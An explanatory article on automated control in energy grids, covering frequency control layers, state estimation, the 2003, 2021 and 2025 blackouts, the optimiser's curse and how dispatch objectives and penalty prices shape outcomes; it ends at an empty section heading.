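# Automated resource allocation in energy systems: when self-optimising machines are safe and when they are not

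## How energy is allocated and which decisions are already automatic

Automated resource allocation in energy systems is the use of software to determine which equipment produces, stores or consumes energy, how much, and when. Such software sets the output of power stations on a national grid and how hard the cooling plant works in an office block or data centre. It may also set when a car charges in a garage. Engineers call such a program a controller. It reads measurements and adjusts equipment accordingly. Most controllers in service follow rules or solve equations that people wrote in advance. A smaller, newer group learns from data, sometimes from the results of its own actions, which raises the question of how far an energy system can safely run itself. The answer depends a good deal on the decision, since many of the fastest ones have been automated for decades.

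### Why supply must match demand at every moment

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators and batteries have to deliver whatever customers draw at the instant they draw it. Frequency shows whether they are doing so. In an alternating-current grid, the large generators all turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, likens each region of generators turning in step to one big machine whose speed is the frequency, normally 60 hertz (cycles per second). When customers draw more than generators supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning shafts, which slow down, and the frequency falls. The frequency rises when customers draw less than generators supply.

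Any device in the region can judge the overall balance of supply and demand from the frequency at its own terminals, without receiving a message. A local failure also affects the whole region. NERC warns that if the remaining generators did not respond when one was lost, the result could be cascading outages or a complete collapse of frequency.

### The layers of control

The fastest devices are protection relays. A relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point and trips a circuit breaker once the reading crosses a preset threshold. It responds to a short circuit within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. Under-frequency relays protect the whole system by cutting off predefined blocks of demand within seconds, or fractions of a second, once the frequency drops to a set value.

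The governors, which control the speed of individual generators, act next. When a large generator fails, which happens somewhere every day, the spinning mass of all the others covers the lost power for the first seconds, but they slow down as a result. Each governor senses the drop and admits more steam, water or fuel, much as cruise control holds a car's speed on a hill. A setting called droop determines how strongly it reacts. At the typical 5 percent droop, a frequency error of 5 percent, or 3 hertz, would make a generator use its full capability, so an error of 0.06 hertz makes it use 2 percent of that capability. After one large generator failed in the western North American grid, the frequency took about ten seconds to reach its lowest point.

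Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency below 60 hertz. Automatic generation control (AGC) brings it back, and at this point control passes from the device to a central computer, the same division that NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) draws between the two layers. The control centre typically collects its measurements every two to six seconds and reduces them to a single number, the area control error. Leaving out small corrections, the formula is:

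ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the area's obligation to support the frequency, a negative number in megawatts (MW) per 0.1 hertz. In NERC's worked example, an area with B = −50 has bought 300 MW from its neighbours, 310 MW is flowing in, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10 MW and the second adds 5 MW, so the error is −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more even though the frequency is already high, because it is taking 10 MW too much from its neighbours and the frequency term offsets only half of that. AGC software then sends raise or lower signals to the generators that provide this service.

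Economic dispatch recalculates the output of each running generator about every five minutes to meet demand at the lowest cost within the network's limits. Unit commitment determines a day ahead which generators will be running. It has to happen early because many thermal plants take hours to start and cannot stop soon afterwards, and because the schedule must include reserve, which is spare capacity that operators can call on within a stated time if a generator or line fails.

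The slow layers also determine how much the fast ones can do. A governor cannot raise the output of a generator that is already running at full capacity, and NERC notes that the amount of connected but unused capacity directly influences how much frequency response is available. A poor day-ahead schedule can therefore leave a working governor unable to respond the following evening. So a new controller may weaken the grid's fastest defences even if it doesn't control them directly.

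Some control loops outside the control room are slower still. A building's heating and cooling controller works over minutes and hours, which is fast enough because walls and air hold their temperature for a while. In a cooling plant, software picks setpoints (target values, such as the temperature of the chilled water), and the pumps, fans and chillers adjust to meet them. A battery can react quickly enough to help with second-by-second balancing, but energy it releases now won't be available later, so its controller has to plan over hours or a day.

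### The parts of a controller

Every controller has the same basic parts, though some are trivial or absent in a simple one. In AGC, the measurements are the frequency and the flows on the lines to neighbouring areas. The model is the number B, which only approximates how the area responds to a change in frequency. The objective is to keep the area control error small, and the constraints are the limits on how far and how fast each generator can change its output. From these the software computes an action, which is an increase or decrease in megawatts shared among the generators. A check can then stop an implausible command before it is sent. The last part is the human override, which lets a dispatcher make adjustments by hand at any time.

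Separating these parts is useful because improving one does not fix a fault in another. If a meter on a boundary line reads 20 MW too high, AGC will correct an imbalance that does not exist, and a better method of choosing actions would only make the wrong correction more efficiently. NERC's full formula includes a term for known metering error for this reason. A governor has hardly any model, which limits both what it can achieve and what it can get wrong.

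### Four kinds of controller

Controllers differ most in how they choose an action. The oldest kind applies fixed rules that set an action for each reading. An engineer can write such a rule on a page and test it against nearly every case.

An optimiser solves a stated problem afresh each time. People write down the objective, the constraints and a model of the system, and the program searches for the best action within those constraints. Economic dispatch works this way. The answer is only as good as the problem statement, but anyone can read that statement, and for many problems the solver can bound how far its answer is from the optimum.

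A learned controller turns measurements into actions using a function, usually a neural network, that training on data has already fixed, so it does not have to solve such a problem each time it acts. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, rewards actions according to their results. The controller is fast and may capture behaviour that nobody had modelled, but its actions are much harder to predict in conditions that its training data did not contain.

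The newest kind is the language-model agent, which combines a language model (software trained to predict text) with tools it can call, such as a power-flow program or a database. It takes an instruction in words, calls a tool, reads the output and calls the next. It can use a proper optimiser for the arithmetic, but it may call the wrong one or give it the wrong data. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages about 90 percent of the electric load in Texas, lists scarce training data from the field, missing safety guardrails and a poor fit with physical principles among the weaknesses of language models. It describes the models as supporting tools for use under expert oversight.

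| Controller | Typical timescale | Usual kind | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Milliseconds to seconds | Fixed rules | Engineers choose the threshold beforehand |
| Governor | Within seconds | Fixed rules | Engineers choose the droop beforehand |
| Automatic generation control | A few seconds per cycle | Fixed rules | Operators watch the error and can adjust by hand |
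| Economic dispatch | About five minutes | Optimiser | Operators can correct inputs and override results |
| Unit commitment | A day ahead | Optimiser | Operators can start further plants |
| Building or cooling plant | Minutes to hours | Fixed rules, sometimes learned | Site staff set limits and can take over |
| Battery schedule | Hours to a day | Optimiser, sometimes learned | The owner sets limits and aims |

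Real installations combine learned models, optimisers and fixed rules. For example, a learned forecast may feed an optimiser whose output then goes through a rule-based check, so it helps to ask which part of an "AI-run" system is learned.

### What "near an agreed optimum" means

People often defend an automated controller by showing that its results are close to the best possible. This comparison requires an agreed optimum, which is the best operating point under an objective and constraints that those responsible for the system accepted in advance. Two separate numbers describe how close the controller comes to that optimum. The cost gap is the extra cost of the controller's action as a share of the optimal cost. The violation measure is how often, and by how much, the controller breaks a constraint.

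In a hypothetical system with demand of 150 MW, generator A can supply up to 120 MW at $30 per megawatt-hour, and generator B can supply up to 80 MW at $60. The line from A can safely carry only 100 MW, so the cheapest safe allocation is 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B, at $6,000 an hour.

- A controller that picks 98 and 52 MW spends $6,060. Its cost gap is 1 percent and it breaks no limit.
- A controller that picks 105 and 45 MW spends $5,850. Its cost gap is *minus* 2.5 percent, and it overloads the line by 5 percent.
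- A controller that picks 70 and 80 MW spends $6,900. It is perfectly safe for the line and wastes 15 percent.

The second controller has a lower cost than the optimum. Binding limits raise the cost, so breaking one tends to save money, and a test that looks only at cost will tend to favour a controller that breaks them. A small cost gap is therefore not evidence that a controller is safe.

A controller that respects every limit in 99.9 percent of five-minute intervals still breaks at least one in about 105 of the 105,120 intervals in a year. These violations may well cluster in heatwaves and storms, when the grid has the least spare capacity. Their size matters as much as their frequency. A hundred overloads of 0.1 percent may be harmless to a line that a single 30 percent overload would trip.

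### Where AI stands in grid control rooms

Older systems (relays, governors, AGC and dispatch programs) still do the direct balancing. Machine learning has so far contributed mostly forecasting, at least in the Texas control room.

ERCOT described two current uses in August 2025. The first is a pair of tools that forecast the charge held in the state's batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers. They forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, update every hour and average several models, with an additional neural network for some extreme weather. Staff view the forecasts on an internal web page. The second is a tool for detecting wrong prices in the real-time market, most of which come from faulty data entering the dispatch program. ERCOT lists this tool as a current use but also describes it as still in development. The check now in service is rule-based, and some errors could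 go undetected for over six months.

ERCOT's list of potential uses is much longer. It includes speeding up the calculation that finds a low-cost dispatch able to withstand equipment failures, and language models that would recommend emergency steps such as cutting off customers. ERCOT calls its assessment of the main list preliminary and names incomplete, scattered data as the first problem to fix. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports on ERCOT's work with MIT, which concerns planning new grid connections rather than live operation.

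Advice and action are harder to separate than this suggests. If a learned forecast puts tomorrow evening's demand 1,000 MW too low and nobody corrects it, unit commitment will start too few plants, even though no learned model has sent an order. AI may also already act by itself in some narrow tasks. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the American research institute RAND, reports that grid operators have begun to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and isolating a fault means operating switches.

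Direct control by AI is easier to find in buildings, where Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known case. RAND researchers modelled what such control could do for a grid, using data from one very cold week in Europe. In the model, automatically adjusting heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Shifting demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but barely affected prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. Because these results come from a model of a single week, they indicate what is possible but are weak evidence of what a working grid would gain.

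Much of the recent news concerns plans. On 22 July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) announced 278 research projects under its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) states that selection does not commit the department to fund any of them. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* puts the available research money at $293 million across all fields. For the grid, DOE's target is to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster.

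According to POWER Magazine, nearly all of the awards are Phase I, the stage that tests whether an idea merits more work. The grid projects include one at the University of Utah on data centres that adjust their demand to suit the grid, and a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks from the Electric Power Research Institute. NLR's *Genesis Mission* lists another, AURORA-AI, on real-time AI for utilities in Alaska. The project closest to the control room is from Siemens Energy, with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and the utility in Orlando. Its title includes "autonomous topology control", which means switching lines in and out to relieve congestion. But under the plan, Phase I will produce only a prototype that ranks safe switching options, and a human operator will review each recommendation before anyone acts on it.

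Some of the underlying tools are further along. GridFM, a project with contributions from more than 150 organisations according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*, builds neural networks that estimate how power flows through a grid without solving the physical equations from scratch each time. Brookhaven's *From Vision to Reality* reports that the project's solver, GENCO, has passed a validation on a full year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's transmission network of 1,200 buses, or junctions. This is evidence of accuracy on a real network, but the test used recorded data, so a wrong answer could not affect the grid. Hendrik Hamann, the Brookhaven scientist who leads the laboratory's work on these models, cites speedups of up to a thousandfold, but for studies of new data-centre connections, which engineers carry out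 long before any power flows.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another DOE laboratory, is working with Amazon Web Services on AI that combines language models with knowledge of grid physics, to reduce the errors that language models make when predicting likely words. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* lists advice on where to shut off power during wildfires among the intended uses. The AI will be tested on scenarios in the laboratory's operations centre.

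## Measurements and models: how a controller can misjudge the system

A control centre cannot measure the whole grid. It receives readings of voltage and power flow from some points on the network. Nearly all of these readings are slightly wrong, and a few are badly wrong. Software has to turn them into one consistent picture, called the state estimate, before it can work out a sensible dispatch. Any error in the estimate carries over into the decisions based on it.

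### How state estimation works

The state of a network is the set of voltages at all its buses. Each voltage has a magnitude and an angle, which is how far its wave is ahead of or behind the wave at a reference bus. Circuit equations then give the flow on every line from these magnitudes and angles. In the formulation for local networks in *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026), the reference voltage is known, so a network of n buses has 2(n − 1) unknowns, or 198 for a network of 100 buses.

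The estimator needs more readings than unknowns, because only the surplus can reveal that a reading is wrong. It also needs a network model, which contains the electrical properties of each line and a list of the lines and switches in service. For any assumed state, the model predicts what each meter should show. The estimator looks for the state whose predictions best fit the actual readings, by minimising

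Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the reading of meter i, hᵢ(x) is the model's prediction for that meter in state x, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the meter's error. Dividing by σᵢ² gives precise meters more weight, so a meter with half the typical error counts four times as much. Flows are not proportional to voltages, so the program starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the estimate barely changes.

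The last step is to reject bad data. *JuliaGrid* (2025), which describes an open-source estimation program, gives the usual test. For each meter, the program divides the gap between reading and prediction (the residual) by the gap that ordinary meter error would produce. If the largest result exceeds a threshold, often about 3, the program discards that meter's reading.

Suppose three meters measure the same 100 MW flow. The typical error is 1 MW for meter A and 2 MW each for B and C. The table shows the test results when only C is faulty and when B and C share a fault.

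| Meter | Reading, C faulty | Normalised residual | Reading, B and C faulty | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 MW | 9.5 | 100 MW | 17.3 |
| B | 103 MW | 1.4 | 130 MW | 11.0 |
| C | 130 MW | 13.4 | 130 MW | 11.0 |

When C alone is faulty, the first fit gives 105.5 MW. The error is large enough to make the accurate meter A look faulty too, so the program removes only the worst reading before fitting again. Without C, the estimate is 100.6 MW. When B and C share a fault, the test discards A, the only correct meter. The new estimate is 130 MW, and the remaining readings agree perfectly. The test can find a faulty meter that disagrees with good ones, but it is poor at detecting faults that agree with each other. With only two meters, it could not tell which was wrong. Many buildings have even less redundancy, and a drifting temperature sensor in a chiller plant may have no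 second sensor to check it against.

### What an optimiser does with a wrong estimate

An optimiser calculates the dispatch as if the estimate were correct. In the earlier two-generator example, the best safe dispatch was 100 MW from the cheaper generator A, the most its line could carry, and 50 MW from the more expensive generator B, at $6,000 an hour. Suppose the line has two circuits and one fails, lowering the safe limit to 80 MW. The best safe dispatch is now 80 MW from A and 70 MW from B, at $6,600 an hour. If the estimate has not been updated, the dispatch program still instructs A to supply 100 MW, which overloads the line by 25 percent. The program's output still shows a cost gap of zero and no broken constraints, and the next run five minutes later will repeat the mistake.

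An error in the other direction wastes money. If a faulty meter shows 110 MW on a line that carries 100, the program will shift 10 MW from A to B, which raises the cost by $300 an hour, or 5 percent. Again, nothing in the program's output would reveal the extra cost.

Optimisation makes such errors matter more because the cheapest solution often lies exactly on a limit, with no margin for error. Operators can add a margin. Holding the line to 95 MW would cost $150 an hour and cover a 5 MW error in the limit, but not the loss of a circuit.

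Three large blackouts show how a wrong picture of the system develops. The failures arose in conventional software, fixed rules and human procedures, not in learned controllers. But a learned controller that relied on the same measurements and assumptions would have had the same gaps.

### August 2003: an estimate that stopped updating

On 14 August 2003, a blackout struck the north-eastern United States, parts of the Midwest, and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), it affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

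Starting at 12:15 Eastern time, nearly four hours before the collapse, inaccurate input data made the state estimator ineffective at MISO, the organisation that coordinated the grid across much of the Midwest. The network model still showed a line in service after it had gone out, so the readings did not match the model. An analyst found and corrected the error but forgot to switch the estimator's automatic five-minute runs back on.

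At 13:31 a generating unit at Eastlake, on Lake Erie, shut down. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm system failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility that owned the unit. The operators did not know this, and a failed alarm system looks the same as one with nothing to report. Over the next two hours, power lines sagged into trees and tripped, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The uncontrolled cascade began a few minutes after 16:00.

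NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, including poor tree clearance. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) also concluded that the blackout was preventable, and called for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. That seems right as a judgement about responsibility, but the order of events also matters for the design of a controller. Both tools failed without making their failure obvious to the people who relied on them. Time-stamping each estimate, and having the controller stop using it beyond a certain age, would be a simple way to catch this particular fault, but it would not catch a fresh estimate calculated from a wrong model.

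### February 2021: a dependency missing from the procedure

In Texas, the gap was an omission in the emergency procedure. When demand exceeds supply and no reserve remains, operators disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, a step called load shedding. During the freeze of February 2021, generation outages in ERCOT's area averaged 34,000 MW for over two consecutive days. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official investigation by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the reliability body (NERC), compares this with an all-time winter peak demand of 69,871 MW.

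ERCOT began rotating blackouts in the early hours of 15 February and eventually shed 20,000 MW. Including neighbouring regions, the total reached 23,418 MW, the largest load shedding in the United States up to that time. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for up to four days, according to the federal report quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

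Some of the customers that lost power were producing or processing gas for power stations. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), which gives the investigation's preliminary findings, states that most of the gas facilities surveyed were not on any list of critical loads or otherwise protected from load shedding. The procedure counted a disconnected block only as a reduction in demand. Suppose a block uses 100 MW and contains a compressor station that supplies fuel to a 150 MW power station. Disconnecting the block would cut demand by 100 MW but supply by 150 MW, leaving the grid 50 MW worse off and forcing operators to disconnect more customers.

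It is less clear how much this loop added to the disaster. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel-supply problems, 60 percent had already had outages, reduced output or failed starts by 14 February, before load shedding began. Weather had also brought down power lines to gas facilities. *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary by Minnesota's association of municipal utilities (MMUA), reports that ERCOT had not anticipated the loop's effect, and that investigators could not determine its size because so many critical gas loads had never been identified. The lack of that information had also made the error possible.

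The same mistake could have happened with exact readings of demand, so better meters would not have helped. An optimiser choosing which blocks to disconnect would probably have made it faster, unless someone had included the link between gas and electricity in its model. That link was known before the 2021 freeze, which FERC counted as the fourth cold-weather event in ten years to endanger the U.S. bulk power system. Gas facilities had also failed in the first, in 2011.

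### April 2025: plants that did not respond to voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to the trade site Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the main investigation, *Expert Panel Final Report*, on 20 March 2026. It describes the event as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

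Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers it. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that a heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one may produce it. Voltage therefore tends to rise when flows fall.

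Most solar and wind plants in Spain operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in constant proportion to the useful power they generated. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 MW absorbs only 10 units if it cuts its output to 50 MW, and none if it disconnects, even if the local voltage is already too high. The rule set reactive power according to the plant's own output and did not account for voltage, which was the quantity that needed controlling.

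Before the collapse, power and voltage oscillated in two episodes, at 12:03 and 12:19. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. Both steps reduced the flow on individual lines, which raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range. The collapse then took less than 90 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large solar and wind plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
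| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

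When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less load, both of which raised the voltage at the plants still connected.

The fixed-ratio rule was one of several causes, and ENTSO-E declined to name a single root cause. Conventional power stations regulated voltage less effectively than expected. They had to match a reference value at least 75 percent of the time, but some did not, and falling short had no economic consequence. Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, had to be switched manually. About 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Some plants had protection settings below the required threshold, so they disconnected while the voltage on the transmission grid was still within the Spanish limit of 435 kilovolts.

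Portugal is the best available comparison. Bialek notes that renewable plants above 1 MW help to control voltage there. No generator in Portugal disconnected before 12:33:18, when the Spanish cascade was well under way. But Portugal also runs its high-voltage grid to a tighter limit of 420 kilovolts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the plants' control rule.

EPRI (2025), the American research institute for the power industry, noted that Spain had required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control for many years but had not used the capability. Solar industry groups say the rules did not allow renewables to take part, pv Europe reported. Spain revised the relevant procedure on 12 June 2025. Cándido reports in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout* that the grid operator blames the regulator for failing to update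 a procedure dating from 2000. The regulator rejects this and has opened 66 investigations into companies, including the grid operator. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the regulator has now calculated the first penalties, for minor infringements.

The emergency defences also contained an outdated assumption. Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but its designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation, which lowers frequency. Disconnecting customers during an overvoltage raises the voltage further. According to Bialek, the investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the system, so this flaw probably did not decide the outcome. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel as concluding that additional inertia (energy stored in spinning machines)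 would not have kept Iberia synchronised with Europe either.

### Why optimisation favours errors

Each of these blackouts involved a specific fault that someone could in principle have found and fixed. A controller that compares many options has a further problem, even if its estimates are correct on average.

Suppose a controller can choose among 100 actions, each of which would save 10 units of cost. Its model estimates each saving with a random, independent error whose standard deviation is 3 units. The estimates will average close to 10, but the controller picks the action with the highest one. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of 100 estimates is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen action will have an estimated saving of about 10 + 2.5 × 3 = 17.5 units but an actual saving of only 10.

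A test on randomly chosen actions would show no bias in the model. The bias comes from selecting the action with the highest predicted saving. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the
controller compares more actions. With 10 actions, the predicted saving of the selected action is about 14.6 units, and with 10,000 it is about 21.6, while the true saving stays at 10. A faster computer that can examine more options will therefore tend to report larger savings without achieving them.

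In this example the result is only disappointing, since all the actions are equally good. The harm is greater when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose 50 familiar actions truly save 10 units each, estimated with an error of 1, and 50 unfamiliar ones truly save 8 units each, estimated with an error of 5. The highest estimate will be about 12.2 units among the familiar actions and about 19.2 among the unfamiliar ones. The controller will therefore nearly always choose an unfamiliar action and save 8 units instead of 10. It favours the actions with the largest estimation errors, even without any instruction to take risks.

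A common remedy is to penalise uncertainty by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each estimate. With a multiple of 3, the leading familiar action scores about 9.2 and the leading unfamiliar one about 4.2, so the controller usually makes the better choice. In the first example, where every estimate is equally uncertain, the penalty does not change the ranking, but it does make the predicted result more realistic. The penalty also makes the controller pass over new actions that are better until someone gathers enough data on them.

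The remedy depends on knowing the uncertainty. Engineers often estimate it by training several models on different samples of the data and measuring how much their answers differ. This captures errors that vary from one model to the next but misses any error that all the models share. Suppose ten models overrate an action by 6 units on average, and their answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5. Subtracting three standard deviations removes 1.5 units and leaves an overestimate of 4.5. Averaging the models doesn't remove the shared error either, because it cancels only the differences between them.

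Models of energy systems are likely to share errors because they tend to have common origins. Ten models trained on the same faulty meter would agree about the wrong flow, much as meters B and C did. Ten models of load shedding in Texas would have agreed that cutting off a gas compressor saved power if none of them included the gas supply. Agreement is strong evidence only when the models could have gone wrong in different ways. Otherwise they need an independent check, such as a physical measurement of what an earlier action achieved or a safety filter that does not use the same model.

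### Conditions absent from the training data

Another common source of error in learned models is the period their training data comes from. When conditions differ from those in the data, which researchers call distribution shift, a neural network still produces a number, often without any sign that the number is a guess. Developers usually report accuracy on test data that resembles the training data, so the reported figure is little guide to performance after such a shift.

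Extreme weather makes up very little of the data a model learns from. Ten years of five-minute data contain about 1.05 million intervals. If the four dangerous cold events that FERC counted had lasted four days each, they would fill only about 4,600 of those intervals, or 0.4 percent. A model could be useless in all of them and still perform well in the other 99.6 percent. ERCOT's demand and battery forecasts use an additional neural network for some extreme weather, which is sensible, but that network can also learn only from the few events on record.

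New equipment changes how a power system behaves, so older data can become misleading even for ordinary days. Around 2010, according to Bialek, power engineers broadly agreed that solar and wind could not exceed 20 to 25 percent of a system's generation without serious problems. The limit in Ireland is now 80 percent. Data centres that can all disconnect at once are also a recent addition, and there is little operating data on them. A controller trained on every hour of European grid operation up to 27 April 2025 would have had no example of a blackout caused by overvoltage.

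Learned state estimators can become much less accurate when their input readings are corrupted. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) describes a neural network for grids with too few phasor measurement units, the precise synchronised meters that record both the magnitude and the angle of a voltage. When readings are too scarce for an ordinary least-squares fit, a trained network can still estimate the grid's state by using patterns from its training data. The researchers corrupted between 10 and 50 percent of the network's input readings on a standard simulated grid of 118 buses, and the estimation errors increased considerably. The errors stayed low when a separate statistical test detected and corrected the bad readings before they reached the network.

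The result supports checking readings before they reach a learned estimator, much as conventional estimation includes a test for bad data. It is weaker evidence that such a check would help during storms or with new equipment. The check can replace a corrupted reading with a more plausible value, but in an unprecedented heatwave the readings are correct but unfamiliar, and "correcting" them towards past patterns would hide the change that the controller needs to respond to. The safer response is to detect that the system has left its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which engineers have tested the controller, and to hand over to a simpler method.

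## Setting the objective: costs, limits and penalty prices

A controller with perfect information about the system can still do harm if people give it the wrong objective or constraints. Economic dispatch is a useful example because the whole problem can be written in a few lines of algebra.

### The dispatch problem in symbols

The program chooses two numbers for each generator i: its output gᵢ and the reserve rᵢ that it keeps available, both in megawatts. It looks for the values that minimise the total cost of generation,

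Σ cᵢgᵢ

while meeting four conditions.

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Supply equals demand | Σ gᵢ = D |
| Generator limits | Lᵢ ≤ gᵢ and gᵢ + rᵢ ≤ Gᵢ |
| Line limits | −Fₖ ≤ fₖ ≤ Fₖ for every line k |
| Reserve | 0 ≤ rᵢ ≤ Rᵢ and Σ rᵢ ≥ R |

Here cᵢ is the cost of one more megawatt-hour from generator i, which is mostly fuel. In a market, the program uses the owner's offer price instead, which may differ from the true cost. D is total demand. This version ignores the small share of energy that the lines lose as heat.

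Lᵢ and Gᵢ are the lowest and highest outputs at which generator i can run. Output and reserve together cannot exceed Gᵢ, because capacity already in use cannot also be held in reserve. fₖ is the flow on line k, and Fₖ is the most the line can safely carry. Electricity spreads over every available path, so each generator affects many lines, and the program calculates the flows from its network model. Rᵢ is how much generator i could add within the required time, such as ten minutes, and R is the reserve the whole system needs.

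Anything missing from these lines does not affect the answer. They do not include emissions, so the program ranks a clean generator and a dirty one equally if they cost the same.

### A worked example

Suppose demand is 250 MW and line limits don't affect the dispatch. A coal plant and a gas plant can each supply up to 200 MW. Per megawatt-hour, coal costs $20 and emits 1.0 tonne of carbon dioxide, while gas costs $35 and emits 0.4 tonnes. The table shows how the cheapest dispatch changes as people add aims to the problem.

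| Problem | Coal | Gas | Reserve held | Generation cost per hour | Emissions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 200 MW | 50 MW | Not required | $5,750 | 220 t |
| 80 MW of reserve, hard limit | 180 MW | 70 MW | 80 MW | $6,050 | 208 t |
| The same, with carbon at $40/t | 110 MW | 140 MW | 80 MW | $7,100 | 166 t |
| Soft reserve at $10/MW, no carbon price | 200 MW | 50 MW | 60 MW | $5,750 | 220 t |
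| Soft reserve at $10/MW, carbon at $45/t | 50 MW | 200 MW | 20 MW | $8,000 | 130 t |

In the second row, the system needs 80 MW of ten-minute reserve. Coal can provide at most 20 MW of it and gas at most 60 MW, so both must provide all they can. Coal has to cut its output to 180 MW to hold its 20 MW in reserve. Replacing the lost 20 MW of output with gas costs $15 per megawatt-hour, or $300 an hour.

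A carbon price of $40 per tonne raises the cost of coal to $60 and that of gas to $51. Gas is now cheaper, so the program uses as much of it as the reserve allows. The generation cost in the table excludes the carbon charge of $6,640. Compared with the second row, the system spends $1,050 more on generation to avoid 42 tonnes, or $25 per tonne, so a carbon price below $25 would not have changed the mix of coal and gas.

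The fourth row removes the carbon price and makes the reserve requirement soft, with a penalty of $10 for each missing megawatt. Leaving out 20 MW of reserve costs $200 in penalties, while providing it costs $300 in fuel, so the optimiser leaves it out. This is correct for the objective it was given, because the penalty values each megawatt of reserve at $10 and providing one costs $15.

A penalty above $15 would fix this case, but the right level depends on the other prices in the problem. With carbon at $40, holding a megawatt of reserve on the gas plant costs $9, so a $10 penalty is enough to keep the full 80 MW. With carbon at $45, holding that megawatt costs $12, which is more than the penalty, so the optimiser stops holding all 60 MW of gas reserve. The $5 rise in the carbon price cuts the emergency reserve from 80 MW to 20 MW, even though the reserve rule hasn't changed.

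### Penalty prices and the value of lost load

Operators still use soft limits because a hard limit can leave the program without a solution. If the example had a hard requirement of 81 MW of reserve, no dispatch would meet it, and the program would fail just when operators most needed a plan. With a soft limit, the program would return the least bad dispatch and report the shortfall.

*Penalty Prices and Scheduling Priorities in CAISO Market* (Fischer, Kalaskar and colleagues, 2020) describes a penalty price as an artificial bid price that gives one claim priority over another. At the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, real energy bids at the time had to be between −$150 and $1,000 per megawatt-hour. Most of the penalties for leaving demand unserved or breaking a limit were well above $1,000, so the program would normally use every real offer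 first.

The penalty for failing to serve customers should in principle reflect the value of lost load, which is what customers would pay to avoid losing a megawatt-hour. Economists estimate it by surveying customers or by dividing economic output by electricity use. The estimates usually run to thousands or tens of thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour and vary widely with the customer, the season and the length of the outage, so any single figure is a crude average.

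The value of reserve follows from the value of lost load. Suppose customers value a lost megawatt-hour at $10,000, and the system has a 1 in 500 chance of needing a particular megawatt of reserve for the next hour. Holding that megawatt is worth $20. The $10 penalty in the example would be right only if the chance were 1 in 1,000. The chance depends on how much reserve is left, because the system is far more likely to need the first megawatt of reserve than the eightieth. Some markets therefore replace the single penalty with a demand curve, on which the price of a missing megawatt rises as the reserve shrinks.

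### Weighted sums, hard limits and priority orders

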